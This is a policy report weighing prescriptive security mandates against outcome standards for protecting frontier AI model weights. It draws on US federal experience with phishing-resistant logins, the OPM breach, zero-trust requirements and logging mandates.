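# Prescriptive technical mandates versus outcome standards for securing frontier AI systems

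## What a security rule can specify, and why it matters for AI models

Governments that want to protect the most capable AI models from theft and tampering can write two broad kinds of security rule. A prescriptive mandate specifies the safeguard or technology a developer must adopt, or the deadline it must meet. An outcome standard sets a required result, such as keeping out a given class of attacker, and lets the developer choose the means. US federal agencies and many private industries have worked under both kinds for more than twenty years. The choice now matters for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, because their most valuable asset is a set of files that a thief can copy.

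### Model weights and what their theft means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), focuses on them because they embody everything expensive about a frontier model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids these costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, the structure its designers fix before training, but might infer it from the weights. Running the model also takes computing power, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

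The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines, and it cannot get the copy back. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked permanently, and cited reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

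Guarding the weights does not stop every loss. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from three US security agencies that China-based companies were using distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them, without access to the original weights. Know-how can also leak. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can hold weights centrally on secured servers, while its techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Rules are therefore easier to write for weights than for techniques, since an inspector can ask where the weight files are and who can read them.

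*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. A developer at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers, who are the most serious threat.

### Why a developer may spend too little on security

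Developers have reasons to guard their weights, since a theft would lose them valuable property and embarrass them. Several have published security frameworks that no law required. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) acknowledge all this in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND study, and add that many of these companies have the money and expertise to act without government help. But if a thief uses a stolen model for a damaging cyberattack, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

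Some invented figures show how this affects spending. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The safeguard lowers the developer's expected losses by 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. That is half the safeguard's price, so a developer that counts only its own losses will turn it down. The safeguard lowers total expected losses, including the developer's, by 0.02 × $5.5 billion, or $110 million a year.

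Competition makes this worse because security costs money and slows work, and a company that believes its rivals are skimping has a reason to skimp too. Mitch and colleagues suggest that common requirements can ease this pressure, provided each company trusts that the others have to meet them.

The argument depends on how much harm falls on others, which nobody has measured. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a private lapse in AI security doing serious damage to society. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time called fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous". If a theft in the example above cost outsiders only $400 million, the safeguard would save $18 million in total, and the developer would be right to refuse it. Strict rules also favour rich companies over small entrants, and they may slow American developers while Chinese competitors work under looser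 rules.

### Four kinds of security rule

Mitch and colleagues based their account of security rules on case studies of US compliance regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, classified information, defence contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. (They list these eight but give the total as seven.) Between January and March 2025 they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which safeguards AI companies find hard to put in place and where the government could help.

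Mitch and colleagues sort requirements into four kinds. Prescriptive mandates specify the safeguard and how to apply it. The payment-card industry's standard, for example, sets detailed requirements for network access and testing, which is possible because shops, banks and payment processors handle similar data in similar ways. Outcome standards set the objective and usually require the organisation to write a plan for reaching it, which a regulator or outside assessor reviews. Under a risk-based framework (they write "risk-informed"), the organisation studies the threats it faces, picks safeguards to match and revises them as the threats change. Hybrids combine these approaches. The US chemical-security programme, for instance, used the quantity of dangerous chemicals on a site to decide which sites it covered, then held those sites to outcome standards.

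Their table of trade-offs has only two rows:

| Kind of rule | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Consistent across organisations; clear, so easier to enforce; easier to understand and adopt | Rigid, and may not fit local circumstances; may encourage box-ticking in place of a security strategy |
| Flexible (outcome-based or risk-based) | Suits varied organisations; leaves room for new methods and new threats; encourages a security mindset | Organisations may use their discretion to underinvest; oversight is complex, costly and hard to scale; heavy burden on small organisations |

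These are informed judgements rather than measured effects. Mitch and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about which approach gives the best security, because so little public data exists on how secure the regulated organisations are. They also caution that some federal officials were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over, that few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and that the cases are mostly American.

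The "flexible" row also combines outcome standards, which require an organisation to achieve a result, with risk-based frameworks, which require it to follow a procedure. Older work on regulation distinguishes between them.

### Planning, acting and results

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide what a company does into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage they apply to. "Technology-based" rules apply to acting and require particular equipment or steps. "Performance-based" rules apply to output and set a level to reach. "Management-based" rules apply to planning and require the company to analyse its own hazards and write procedures for controlling them. US food-safety rules are management-based. A meat processor has to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points at which it can control them, and monitor each point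 against a limit it sets itself. A risk-based framework for cybersecurity is also management-based.

In their analysis, two conditions determine which type of rule suits a problem. If companies have similar operations and stable technology, the government can identify a good safeguard and require everyone to use it. If the government can cheaply measure the output, or something closely correlated with it, a performance rule is workable and usually costs less, because each company can find its own cheapest way to comply. The case for management-based rules is strongest where companies differ and outputs are hard to measure, because companies know far more about their own risks than the regulator does. But that knowledge may not reduce risk, since a company can write a plan and change nothing. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to write plans but not to carry them out.

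Frontier AI doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The developers are few and do similar work, which favours prescription, but their technology changes quickly, which counts against it. The outcome is also hard to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences were good, that no serious attacker tried, or that the developer failed to notice a theft. A regulator that wants an outcome standard for securing model weights therefore needs a proxy, such as the result of a staged attack by professional testers, and the standard can be no better than that proxy.

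The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by the body that advises the US government on science, adds a second distinction. In the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the scheme, the committee separates rules on means from rules on ends, and then asks whether a rule is aimed at one contributor to a problem ("micro") or at the whole problem ("macro"). This gives four types:

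- micro-means: install a particular type of valve
- micro-ends: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level
- macro-means: set up and run a safety management programme
- macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards.

The scheme separates emission limits from requirements to run a management programme, both of which people call "performance-based". A rule requiring a management programme specifies what a company must do but doesn't guarantee a result. In that sense a risk-based framework is prescriptive, because it specifies the analysis a company must do but not the safeguards. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), growing interest in rules of this type prompted the study.

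Macro-ends rules mostly work by punishing the company after the harm. The committee doubts that this is enough for catastrophes, because companies may not believe that an accident will happen to them, and bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would pay. A law that only made developers liable for stolen weights would have the same problem, in addition to the underinvestment it was meant to fix.

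The National Academies committee gives little weight to general lists of pros and cons, and tells regulators to fit the design to the problem, the industry and their own capacity to enforce it. Its *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* reports that safety regulators for pipelines and offshore oil in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway all use a combination of the four types of design.

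### One risk written as four rules

Compromised staff credentials are one of RAND's nine categories of attack on model weights, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Suppose an engineer types a password into a fake login page, and the attacker then uses it on the real one. A regulator could address this in any of the four ways.

A prescriptive mandate might read, "By 1 March, every employee who can reach systems that hold model weights must log in with a hardware security key." A security key is a small device that responds only to the genuine site. The inspector asks for a list of the accounts, checks their login settings and tries to get into a sample of the accounts with only a password. This takes a few days, and two inspectors should reach the same answer, but they wouldn't learn whether an attacker could get in by some other route.

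An outcome standard could be worded, "An outsider who holds an employee's password must not be able to reach the weights." The developer might meet it by using security keys, accepting logins only from company laptops, or requiring a second person's approval before anyone reads the files. To test compliance, the inspector gives a team of testers a working password and some weeks to try to reach the weights. The developer fails if they succeed. If they don't, the inspector knows only that this team couldn't do it in the time it had, and a better team might.

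Written as a *risk-based framework*, the rule would read, "Each year the developer must assess how outsiders could obtain staff credentials, choose safeguards in proportion to the risk, record its reasons and put the safeguards in place." The inspector now reads documents to check whether the assessment covers fake login pages and whether the safeguards follow from it, then confirms that the safeguards are in place. A developer may conclude that codes sent by text message are good enough, though a fake page can collect those too, so the inspector needs the expertise and authority to disagree.

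A hybrid rule might read, "Accounts that can reach the weights must use security keys. The developer chooses safeguards for all other accounts by risk assessment, and once a year testers who hold a stolen password must fail to reach the weights." The inspector must check the keys, judge the risk assessment, and evaluate the test, which requires three sets of skills and costs more. Some hybrids also accept a compensating control, an alternative safeguard that meets the same objective as the prescribed one. The payment-card standard does this and leaves the inspector to judge whether the alternative is equivalent.

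### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is how fully organisations have done what a rule requires. Effectiveness is how much doing so reduces successful attacks or the damage they cause. Coglianese and Lazer similarly define effectiveness by a rule's impact on the social goal behind it, and set aside whether the benefits exceed the costs.

Compliance and effectiveness do not always match. A developer that gives every engineer a security key complies fully with the prescriptive rule above, but thefts may continue at the old rate if attackers respond by bribing an engineer. Another developer may break the rule by leaving ten accounts on passwords, yet keep the weights where none of those accounts can reach them. Under a perfectly measured outcome standard, compliance and effectiveness would coincide, which is much of its appeal, but a test with one stolen password measures only part of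 effectiveness.

A certificate of compliance is even weaker evidence. Mitch and colleagues cite an evaluation of the scanning tools that check compliance with the payment-card standard. It found that some tools missed known vulnerabilities and that organisations with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Much of the RAND study's evidence also concerns compliance. It links weak leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement to patchier adoption of safeguards, but does not show how many break-ins the safeguards prevented.

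Evidence of effectiveness is scarcer, especially for rare disasters, where the National Academies warn that a rule's effect is difficult to measure. Expert opinion does not make up for the shortage. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about 11 categories of measures over three rounds and found limited optimism.

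### The federal bodies that write and check the rules

Five kinds of federal body recur in the American record:

- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues policy memoranda that federal agencies must follow.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian agencies' networks and works with private industry.
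- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and catalogues of controls (a control is a single safeguard), which other bodies often make binding.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies and programmes for Congress.
- Inspectors general are independent watchdogs inside individual departments and agencies, and audit their programmes, including the security of their systems.

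## Requiring phishing-resistant logins

Since 2004, the US government has required its agencies to have staff log in with something stronger than a password. This requirement is a good test of a prescriptive mandate because the safeguard is specific, auditors can count who uses it, and researchers have measured how well it works.

### How a fake login page works, and what defeats it

Suppose an engineer gets a text message warning that her password is about to expire. The link leads to a copy of her company's login page, at a web address that an attacker registered because it looks like the real one. The attack then runs as follows:

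1. The engineer types her username and password, and the attacker's software enters them on the real login page.
2. The real site accepts the password and asks for further proof, such as a six-digit code from her phone.
3. The fake page asks her for the code. She types it in, and the software passes it on before it expires.
4. The real site accepts the code and sends the attacker's browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps a user logged in. From then on the attacker needs neither password nor code.

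Multi-factor authentication requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. It stops an attacker who has only a guessed or bought password. But users can still be tricked into giving away a code, or into tapping "approve" on a phone prompt because they think the login is their own. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) warns that attackers can fully automate this kind of phishing and run it cheaply on a large scale.

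An employee who logs in with a security key doesn't have to type anything. When she registers the key with her company's site, the device creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the device and a public key that the site stores. The pair works only for that site's web address. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a new, long random number. The browser adds the address of the page it is on, and the device signs both with the private key when she touches it. The site uses the public key to check the signature, then confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

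The phishing attack fails even if the fake page completely fools the engineer. The browser gives the device the fake page's address, and the device has no key pair for that address, so it produces nothing the attacker can use. The real site would also reject a signature that contained the wrong address. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login has a new challenge.

The federal Personal Identity Verification (PIV) smart card also stores a private key on its chip, and the user enters a PIN to unlock the key. When the user logs in to a website with the card, it signs data specific to the encrypted connection between the user's computer and the server. If the user connects to an attacker's server, the attacker can't reuse the signature to log in to the real site, because that login uses a different connection.

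### Ten years of cards that few people used

In *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-12*, Bush (2004) gave the Commerce Department six months to write a standard for identity cards. Agencies then had eight months to require the cards, "to the maximum extent practicable", for entering buildings and logging in to information systems. NIST published the standard in February 2005. OMB set later dates for issuing the cards and requiring their use: October 2007 for most staff and October 2008 for those with more than 15 years' service.

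FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* says that no agency met the 2007 goal for issuing cards. It cites a GAO finding that OMB had contributed to the slow progress by emphasizing issuing cards over using them.

GAO's *Personal ID Verification* (2011) found that the eight agencies it audited had issued ID cards to 91% of their employees and 69% of their contractors, but none required the cards as the main way to log in. NASA had put card readers on 83% of its Windows desktops and adapted 622 applications, yet its officials estimated that only 10% of users logged in with a card. Users told NASA they saw no benefit because they still needed a password for other software. Federal News Network's *Agencies using HSPD-12 as ‘glorified ID cards’* (2011) reported that Gregory Wilshusen, who wrote the audit, said some agencies treated the cards as "glorified ID cards".

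NASA's adoption rate for login cards depends on what is counted. Card readers were installed on 83% of its Windows desktops, but only 10% of users logged in with cards. The share of accounts that a stolen password could not open may have been close to zero, because even people who used cards could still log in without them. Optional cards therefore do little to stop phishing.

The agencies blamed a lack of money, other priorities, and the cost of bringing staff in remote offices to a station that could take their fingerprints. GAO also found that agencies had no procedures for people without a card. An agency with no other plan for someone who left a card at home has to leave password logins switched on.

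Three years later, OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2015) put card use at 72% of users in fiscal 2014, close to the 75% target. The Defense Department accounted for most of those users, and without it the figure was 41%. Five agencies were at zero, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had told GAO in 2011 that it would finish by the end of that year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the background investigations of people with security clearances, was at 1%.

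### The OPM breach and the cyber sprint

By then OPM had already lost many of those files. Krebs on Security (2016) gives the sequence from a report by the Republican staff of a House committee. On 7 May 2014 an intruder logged in to OPM's network with the credentials of a contractor, KeyPoint, and installed malware and a backdoor (a hidden way back in). OPM was watching a different intruder, whom it expelled on 27 May without noticing the new one. In July and August the new intruder copied background investigation files covering 21.5 million people. The intruder také 4.2 million personnel records in December and began stealing fingerprint data on 26 March 2015.

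The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) called the breach preventable but was more cautious about how much login cards would have helped. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the investigators found that 99% of users needed only a password, and that requiring cards when OPM first learned of the threat could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the theft.

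This seems about right, though much depends on when OPM began requiring cards. In May 2014 the attackers logged in with a contractor's stolen credentials, which would probably have failed if OPM had required a card. Once the backdoor was in place, a login rule could do much less, and the fingerprint theft apparently came after OPM had introduced two-factor remote logins in early 2015. OPM had also kept too few logs to establish exactly how the attackers first got in. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the report played down the role of contractors and the weakness of the security rules that applied to them. HSPD-12 covered contractors, but GAO had found in 2011 that agencies were slower to give them cards.

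In June 2015, soon after the breach became public, the government's chief information officer announced a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint". Civilian agencies raised card use from 42% of users to 72% during the sprint and to 81% by 16 November, according to OMB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2016). Including Defense, the November figure was 83%. Among OPM's ordinary users, card use rose from 0% to 99% in a year. At the State Department, it rose from 0% to 100% among privileged users, meaning administrators and others with wide control over systems. At the Energy Department, it fell from 25% to 7% among privileged users and from 29% to 11% among the rest.

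Agencies supplied these numbers themselves, and OMB was still working with inspectors general on ways to validate them. Even if some are too high, the change was large, and it didn't come from a new requirement, since the duty to use the cards was already ten years old. In 2015, agencies also had a short deadline, close attention from the White House and a very public example of what could happen without the cards.

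### From a second factor to a phishing-resistant one

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, gave civilian agencies 180 days, until November, to adopt multi-factor authentication. Agencies that couldn't do so had to explain why in writing. The order did not require phishing-resistant methods, so codes sent by text message would have counted. About a year later, members of a House subcommittee complained that only 13 agencies "out of dozens" had fully deployed multi-factor authentication, according to PubKGroup's *CISO and CISA Report to Congress on Cyber EO Progress*. That count doesn't measure how close the other agencies were, and it isn't comparable with the 2015 percentages, which measured users.

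OMB tightened the requirement in January 2022 with the *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (memorandum M-22-09), which also covers networks, devices and data. Its identity section requires phishing-resistant logins for agency staff, contractors and partners. For these users' routine access, agencies must stop accepting codes sent by text or voice call, other one-time codes and push prompts. Users must prove who they are to each application, not just to the network, because an intruder who got onto the network could otherwise reach everything on it. Agencies need only offer the public a phishing-resistant option, since some people lack suitable devices. Agencies had until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet the strategy's goals.

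The memo is a better-designed rule than HSPD-12. The 2004 directive led to a single standard card, which some systems could not accept. OMB instead requires logins to resist phishing, and it accepts both the card and devices built on the open Web Authentication standard, including most security keys. This is still a prescriptive mandate, because an agency can't substitute better staff training or closer monitoring. But it leaves room for new products, and an inspector can check compliance about as easily as with a single required card.

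The same memo also shows that a prescriptive rule can make agencies less safe. It gave them a year to drop password policies that require special characters or regular changes, because such rules "have long been known to lead to weaker passwords in real-world use". Agencies that had enforced those policies had been complying with an earlier rule, and stopped only after a new rule required it.

Agencies now use a questionnaire, CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), to report how many of their systems enforce a phishing-resistant login, how many accept a method that attackers can phish, and how many let people in with just a password. A system belongs in the first group only if the phishing-resistant login is mandatory, so NASA's optional cards of 2011 would not have qualified. Agencies also report how many of the weaker systems have compensating controls, and how many of those an assessor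 has checked in the past year. The published questionnaire is blank, so it doesn't show agencies' answers, and the 2022 count of 13 agencies came too early to show whether agencies met the 2024 deadline.

### How much the control reduces break-ins

OMB tried to measure the effect of login cards from the government's own incident reports. It sorted incidents by type and judged that card use could have prevented 44% of those at civilian agencies in fiscal 2015. It also reported that such incidents fell by about 16% between the second and fourth quarters, as card use rose from 72% to 83%. These figures are weak evidence of the cards' effect. The fourth-quarter total (6,314) was almost the same as the first-quarter total (6,390), when card use was also 72%. The categories are also broad and include cases where staff emailed personal data without encrypting it, which a login card does not prevent.

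Better evidence comes from companies that can watch attacks on very large numbers of accounts. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New Research: How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking*, report a year-long study by Google with researchers at New York University and the University of California, San Diego. They looked at real attempts to take over Google accounts and recorded how many each kind of login check blocked:

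| Login check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row needs some caution because Google didn't hand out keys at random, and people who choose to use only a security key are probably careful in other ways. A year without a successful attack also doesn't mean that none is possible. Still, the ranking fits how the methods work, and the gaps are widest for targeted attacks, which are aimed at a particular victim.

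Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity, using human reviewers to identify which ones attackers had entered. Comparing accounts with and without multi-factor authentication, they estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Authenticator apps did better than text messages. Microsoft sells these products, and the comparison was again not randomised, but the effect is so large that moderate bias would not change the conclusion.

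Most attacks on ordinary business accounts are automated attempts with guessed or leaked passwords, so Microsoft's finding that any second factor stops 99% of takeovers is a poor guide to targeted attacks. In Google's data, text-message codes let through 24% of targeted attacks, which a government agency, or a company with something that foreign intelligence services want, has to expect. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the extra gain from a phishing-resistant factor is too small to justify replacing equipment across the government under M-22-09.

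A phishing campaign in 2022 came close to a direct test of phishing-resistant logins. *The Mechanics of a Sophisticated Phishing Scam and How We Stopped It* (Prince, Stinson-Diess and Zaman, 2022) is the internet company Cloudflare's account of the attack on its staff. On 20 July, at least 76 employees received text messages, all within a minute, that led to a copy of the company's login page. The page sent each password to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code, as in the steps above. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare requires security keys for all staff. At about the same time, a similar attack breached Twilio, another technology company.

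Cloudflare sells security products, so it had a strong incentive to publish a success. The episode is still informative because the other defences had failed. The messages arrived, the page looked convincing, and three people believed it. Because this was one campaign against one company, it shows that the control can work under a real attack but not how often it does.

### Ways round a security key

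A phishing-resistant login protects the moment of logging in. Attackers who can't get past it look for another way, and several exist.

Phishing-resistant logins don't prevent attackers from using stolen session tokens. After an engineer logs in with her security key, her browser holds a token that keeps her logged in, perhaps for hours. Malware on her laptop can copy the token, and an attacker can then use it from another machine without the site checking the key again. Shorter sessions reduce the danger, as do tokens that work on only one device, but a rule about logins may not mention these separate safeguards.

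Attackers also telephone the help desk. A caller claiming to be an employee with a lost key may persuade staff to register a new one or switch the requirement off for a day. OMB recognises account recovery as a potential bypass and tells agencies to make it exceptional and difficult, for instance by checking identity in person or over live video. Such checks take time, and people often need to recover accounts. In the Google research, 38% of users in one experiment did not have their phone to hand when the login check required it.

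Phishing-resistant logins don't stop a malicious insider, because the key correctly confirms the employee's identity. They also don't stop an intruder who enters through a software flaw or who has already left a backdoor, as happened at OPM.

The keys are still worth using, but a rule on logins should probably cover recovery procedures too, because attackers who face a strict login and a lax help desk will mostly phone the help desk instead.

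### Why the last few accounts matter

Most of the targets in the federal record are percentages, such as 75% in fiscal 2014 and 85% for ordinary users in 2015. To see what a percentage can hide, suppose an organisation has 2,000 accounts. Accounts with the control are safe from phishing, and a phisher has a 1% chance per year of getting into each account without it, independently of the others.

With no protection, the expected number of compromised accounts is 2,000 × 0.01, or 20. If the organisation protects 95% of its accounts, 100 remain exposed, and the expected number falls to 100 × 0.01, or 1. The chance that all 100 avoid compromise is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one break-in is still about 63%.

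| Accounts without the control | Coverage | Expected compromises | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 95% | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 99.95% | 0.01 | 1% |

Whether 95% is good enough depends on the harm. If each compromised account costs about the same to clean up, the organisation has cut its losses by 95%, which is a good result. But if a single intruder can copy everything of value, the relevant figure is the 63%, and most of the remaining work is securing the last hundred accounts.

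The real risk may well be higher, because attackers don't choose accounts at random. If they concentrate on those that still accept a password, each account's yearly chance of being broken into might rise from 1% to 3%, and the chance of at least one break-in would be about 95%. The exceptions also tend to be contractors, staff in remote places and old systems, which are the accounts an organisation watches least. However, an exposed account that can't reach anything important adds little to the risk that matters.

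A rule should therefore sort exceptions by what each account can reach. OMB did some of this in 2015, when it raised the target for privileged users to 100% and kept 85% for everyone else. But covering all privileged users is not always enough. According to OMB's later report, OPM's coverage in fiscal 2014 was 100% for privileged users and 0% for ordinary ones, and the intruder still got in with a contractor's login and moved on from there. Every account from which someone could work their way to the valuable data needs to be covered. At a company that trains frontier models, that could include the accounts of many people who have no direct access to the weights.

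Legacy systems are the hardest case because they are too old to accept a card or key and expensive to replace. A common compromise is to put the old system on an internal network that users can enter only with a card. CISA's questionnaire lists such systems separately but still classes them as accepting a single factor. This is fair, since the arrangement keeps out a phisher on the internet but not an intruder who is already on the network with a stolen password. For sensitive systems that agencies can't soon modernise, OMB also allows tools that issue a short-lived password for a single session, though not as a routine substitute for modernising them. A regulator can accept either arrangement for a time if the exception names the system, lists what someone could reach from it, and has an end date. HSPD-12's "maximum extent practicable" required none of these, and ten years later five agencies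 were still at zero.

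## Requiring zero trust, event logs and fast patching

Phishing-resistant logins were one part of OMB's zero-trust memo of January 2022. Its other requirements ranged from a setting that an administrator can change in an afternoon to a redesign of an agency's whole network. For comparison, OMB's 2021 logging memo was precise but applied to every system an agency ran, while CISA's patching directive of the same year essentially required agencies to fix listed flaws by a set date. Agencies got much further with patching than with logging, though the reason is less clear.

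### The five pillars of the zero-trust memo

A zero-trust network checks the user and the device at each request, wherever the request comes from. In older designs, a firewall filters traffic at the network's boundary, and the systems inside mostly accept one another's requests without these checks.

OMB grouped the goals of its memo (M-22-09) under five "pillars" that CISA had defined:

- Identity: staff log in with centrally managed accounts and phishing-resistant methods.
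- Devices: the agency keeps a complete inventory of its devices and can detect and respond to attacks on them.
- Networks: the agency encrypts its internal traffic and starts to split its network into isolated parts.
- Applications: the agency treats every application as if it were on the open internet, has outsiders test it, and welcomes reports of flaws.
- Data: the agency sorts its data by how much protection they need and monitors access to the sensitive ones.

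Some of these demands are concrete. Agencies had to encrypt DNS requests, the look-ups that turn a web address into a numerical one, which anyone watching the network can otherwise read. They also had to encrypt all web traffic inside their networks, whereas earlier rules had covered only services reachable from the internet. An inspector can check compliance by capturing some traffic and seeing whether it is readable. But the DNS rule applied only "wherever it is technically supported". OMB also saw no clear way to guarantee encryption for email, and only told CISA to study the options.

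The requirement to isolate systems from one another concerns their overall design. OMB let each agency choose among several approaches and asked for a roadmap, which was all an inspector could check at first. The data pillar was even vaguer, since its stated goal was for agencies to be on "a clear, shared path" towards better protection.

Agencies had 60 days to submit a plan for meeting the September 2024 deadline. For the first two years, they had to fund the work from their own budgets or apply to sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for upgrading government computers.

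### What the zero-trust audits found

The best evidence on civilian agencies comes from an audit of Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, the programme M-22-09 relies on for device inventories. Under the programme, CISA supplies agencies with monitoring tools and collects the results on a federal dashboard. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed 23 large civilian agencies. Officials at 22 said the programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack, but 21 agencies had not fully implemented its tools for network security and data protection, and several said they were waiting for guidance from CISA. These are officials' own answers, and they don't show how many agencies met the 2024 deadline. They suggest that agencies found it easier to count and scan devices than to control what moves between them.

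A separate law required each Defense Department component to write a zero-trust plan. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance* (2025) examined 11 of 45 components and found that seven had complete plans. The Defense Legal Services Agency had submitted none. Some officials said they first had to find out what equipment they owned. The department also had no finished zero-trust policies for weapon systems or for operational technology, the hardware and software behind its daily operations.

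That audit assessed paperwork, not networks. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) came a little closer to measuring progress by asking 24 large Defense business programmes whether they were implementing zero trust. Twenty said yes, and the other four had no plan for meeting the department's 2027 deadline. But "implementing" can mean anything from a first purchase to a nearly finished system, so some of the 20 may be no harder for an intruder to move through than before.

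### SolarWinds and the case for logs

A log is a record of events on a system, such as who logged in, which files they opened and where they sent data. OMB's logging memo, M-21-31, was one response to the SolarWinds intrusion, as Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) notes. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management product. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, installed the update. The hackers spent months inside some networks before a security company discovered them that December.

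Investigators then had to work out which systems the hackers had entered and what they had taken. Agencies without logs from those months could not determine this. OPM had the same problem after its breach. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reviewed what 23 large civilian agencies did next. Eighteen wrote reports on the lessons, and 14 of those identified a need for action, such as updating policies on incident response, logging or patching. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 required OMB to set logging requirements, which OMB issued that August as memorandum M-21-31.

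Logs can also reveal an intrusion while it is still under way. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read State Department mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud. No login rule at the department could have kept them out. The department's security team detected them in June because it had written its own alert for a log that records access to individual mail items. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the intrusion, reported that this log came only with a more expensive Microsoft licence, which the department had bought. Microsoft later offered the log to customers on cheaper plans.

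By then the hackers had been reading mail for about a month and had taken some 60,000 messages from the department. Detecting the breach still helped protect future mail and alert other victims. Detection would do less for a company guarding model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. An alert prevents the loss only if someone acts on it before the transfer finishes.

### Why most agencies missed the logging deadlines

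M-21-31 set out which events agencies had to log, in what format and for how long, and ranked the requirements by how useful the data would be for detecting threats. It then gave agencies two years to climb through a series of tiers. GAO counted how far the 23 agencies had got when the time ran out:

| Tier | What the agency logs | Due date | Agencies, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Not all of the most critical items | None | 17 |
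| 1, basic | All items of the highest criticality | 27 August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Highest and intermediate criticality | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Items at every level of criticality | 27 August 2023 | 3 |

The count makes agencies look worse than they were. A single system below tier 1 put the whole agency at tier 0, including one agency that had done 98% of the tier 1 work. The State Department was also at tier 0, two months after its logs had exposed the email theft. It evidently had a useful log on a system that attackers wanted, but the tiers didn't reflect that.

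Most agencies were nonetheless far behind. Ten gave no updated date for reaching tier 3. Seventeen said they needed more storage, and 17 also cited funding or limited resources. One was collecting 7 terabytes of log data a day and estimated that full compliance would require 70 a day. Twelve agencies described technical obstacles such as old systems, and eight were short of staff. One thought it would have to triple the team responsible, and another estimated that the job would take more than nine years unless it got more money for contractors.

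The three agencies at tier 3 were the Department of Agriculture, the Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation. Officials at the first two credited work begun before OMB issued the memo. Part of the apparent compliance therefore came from earlier investment, and the two-year deadline may have had less effect than even three successes out of 23 would suggest.

GAO recommended that 19 of the lagging agencies finish meeting the logging requirements. In May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open, because none of the agencies had given GAO enough evidence to close them. That month, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) withdrew M-21-31 with immediate effect. Vought, OMB's director, credited M-21-31 with improving agencies' basic capabilities but wrote that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of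 logs without a clear use, had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

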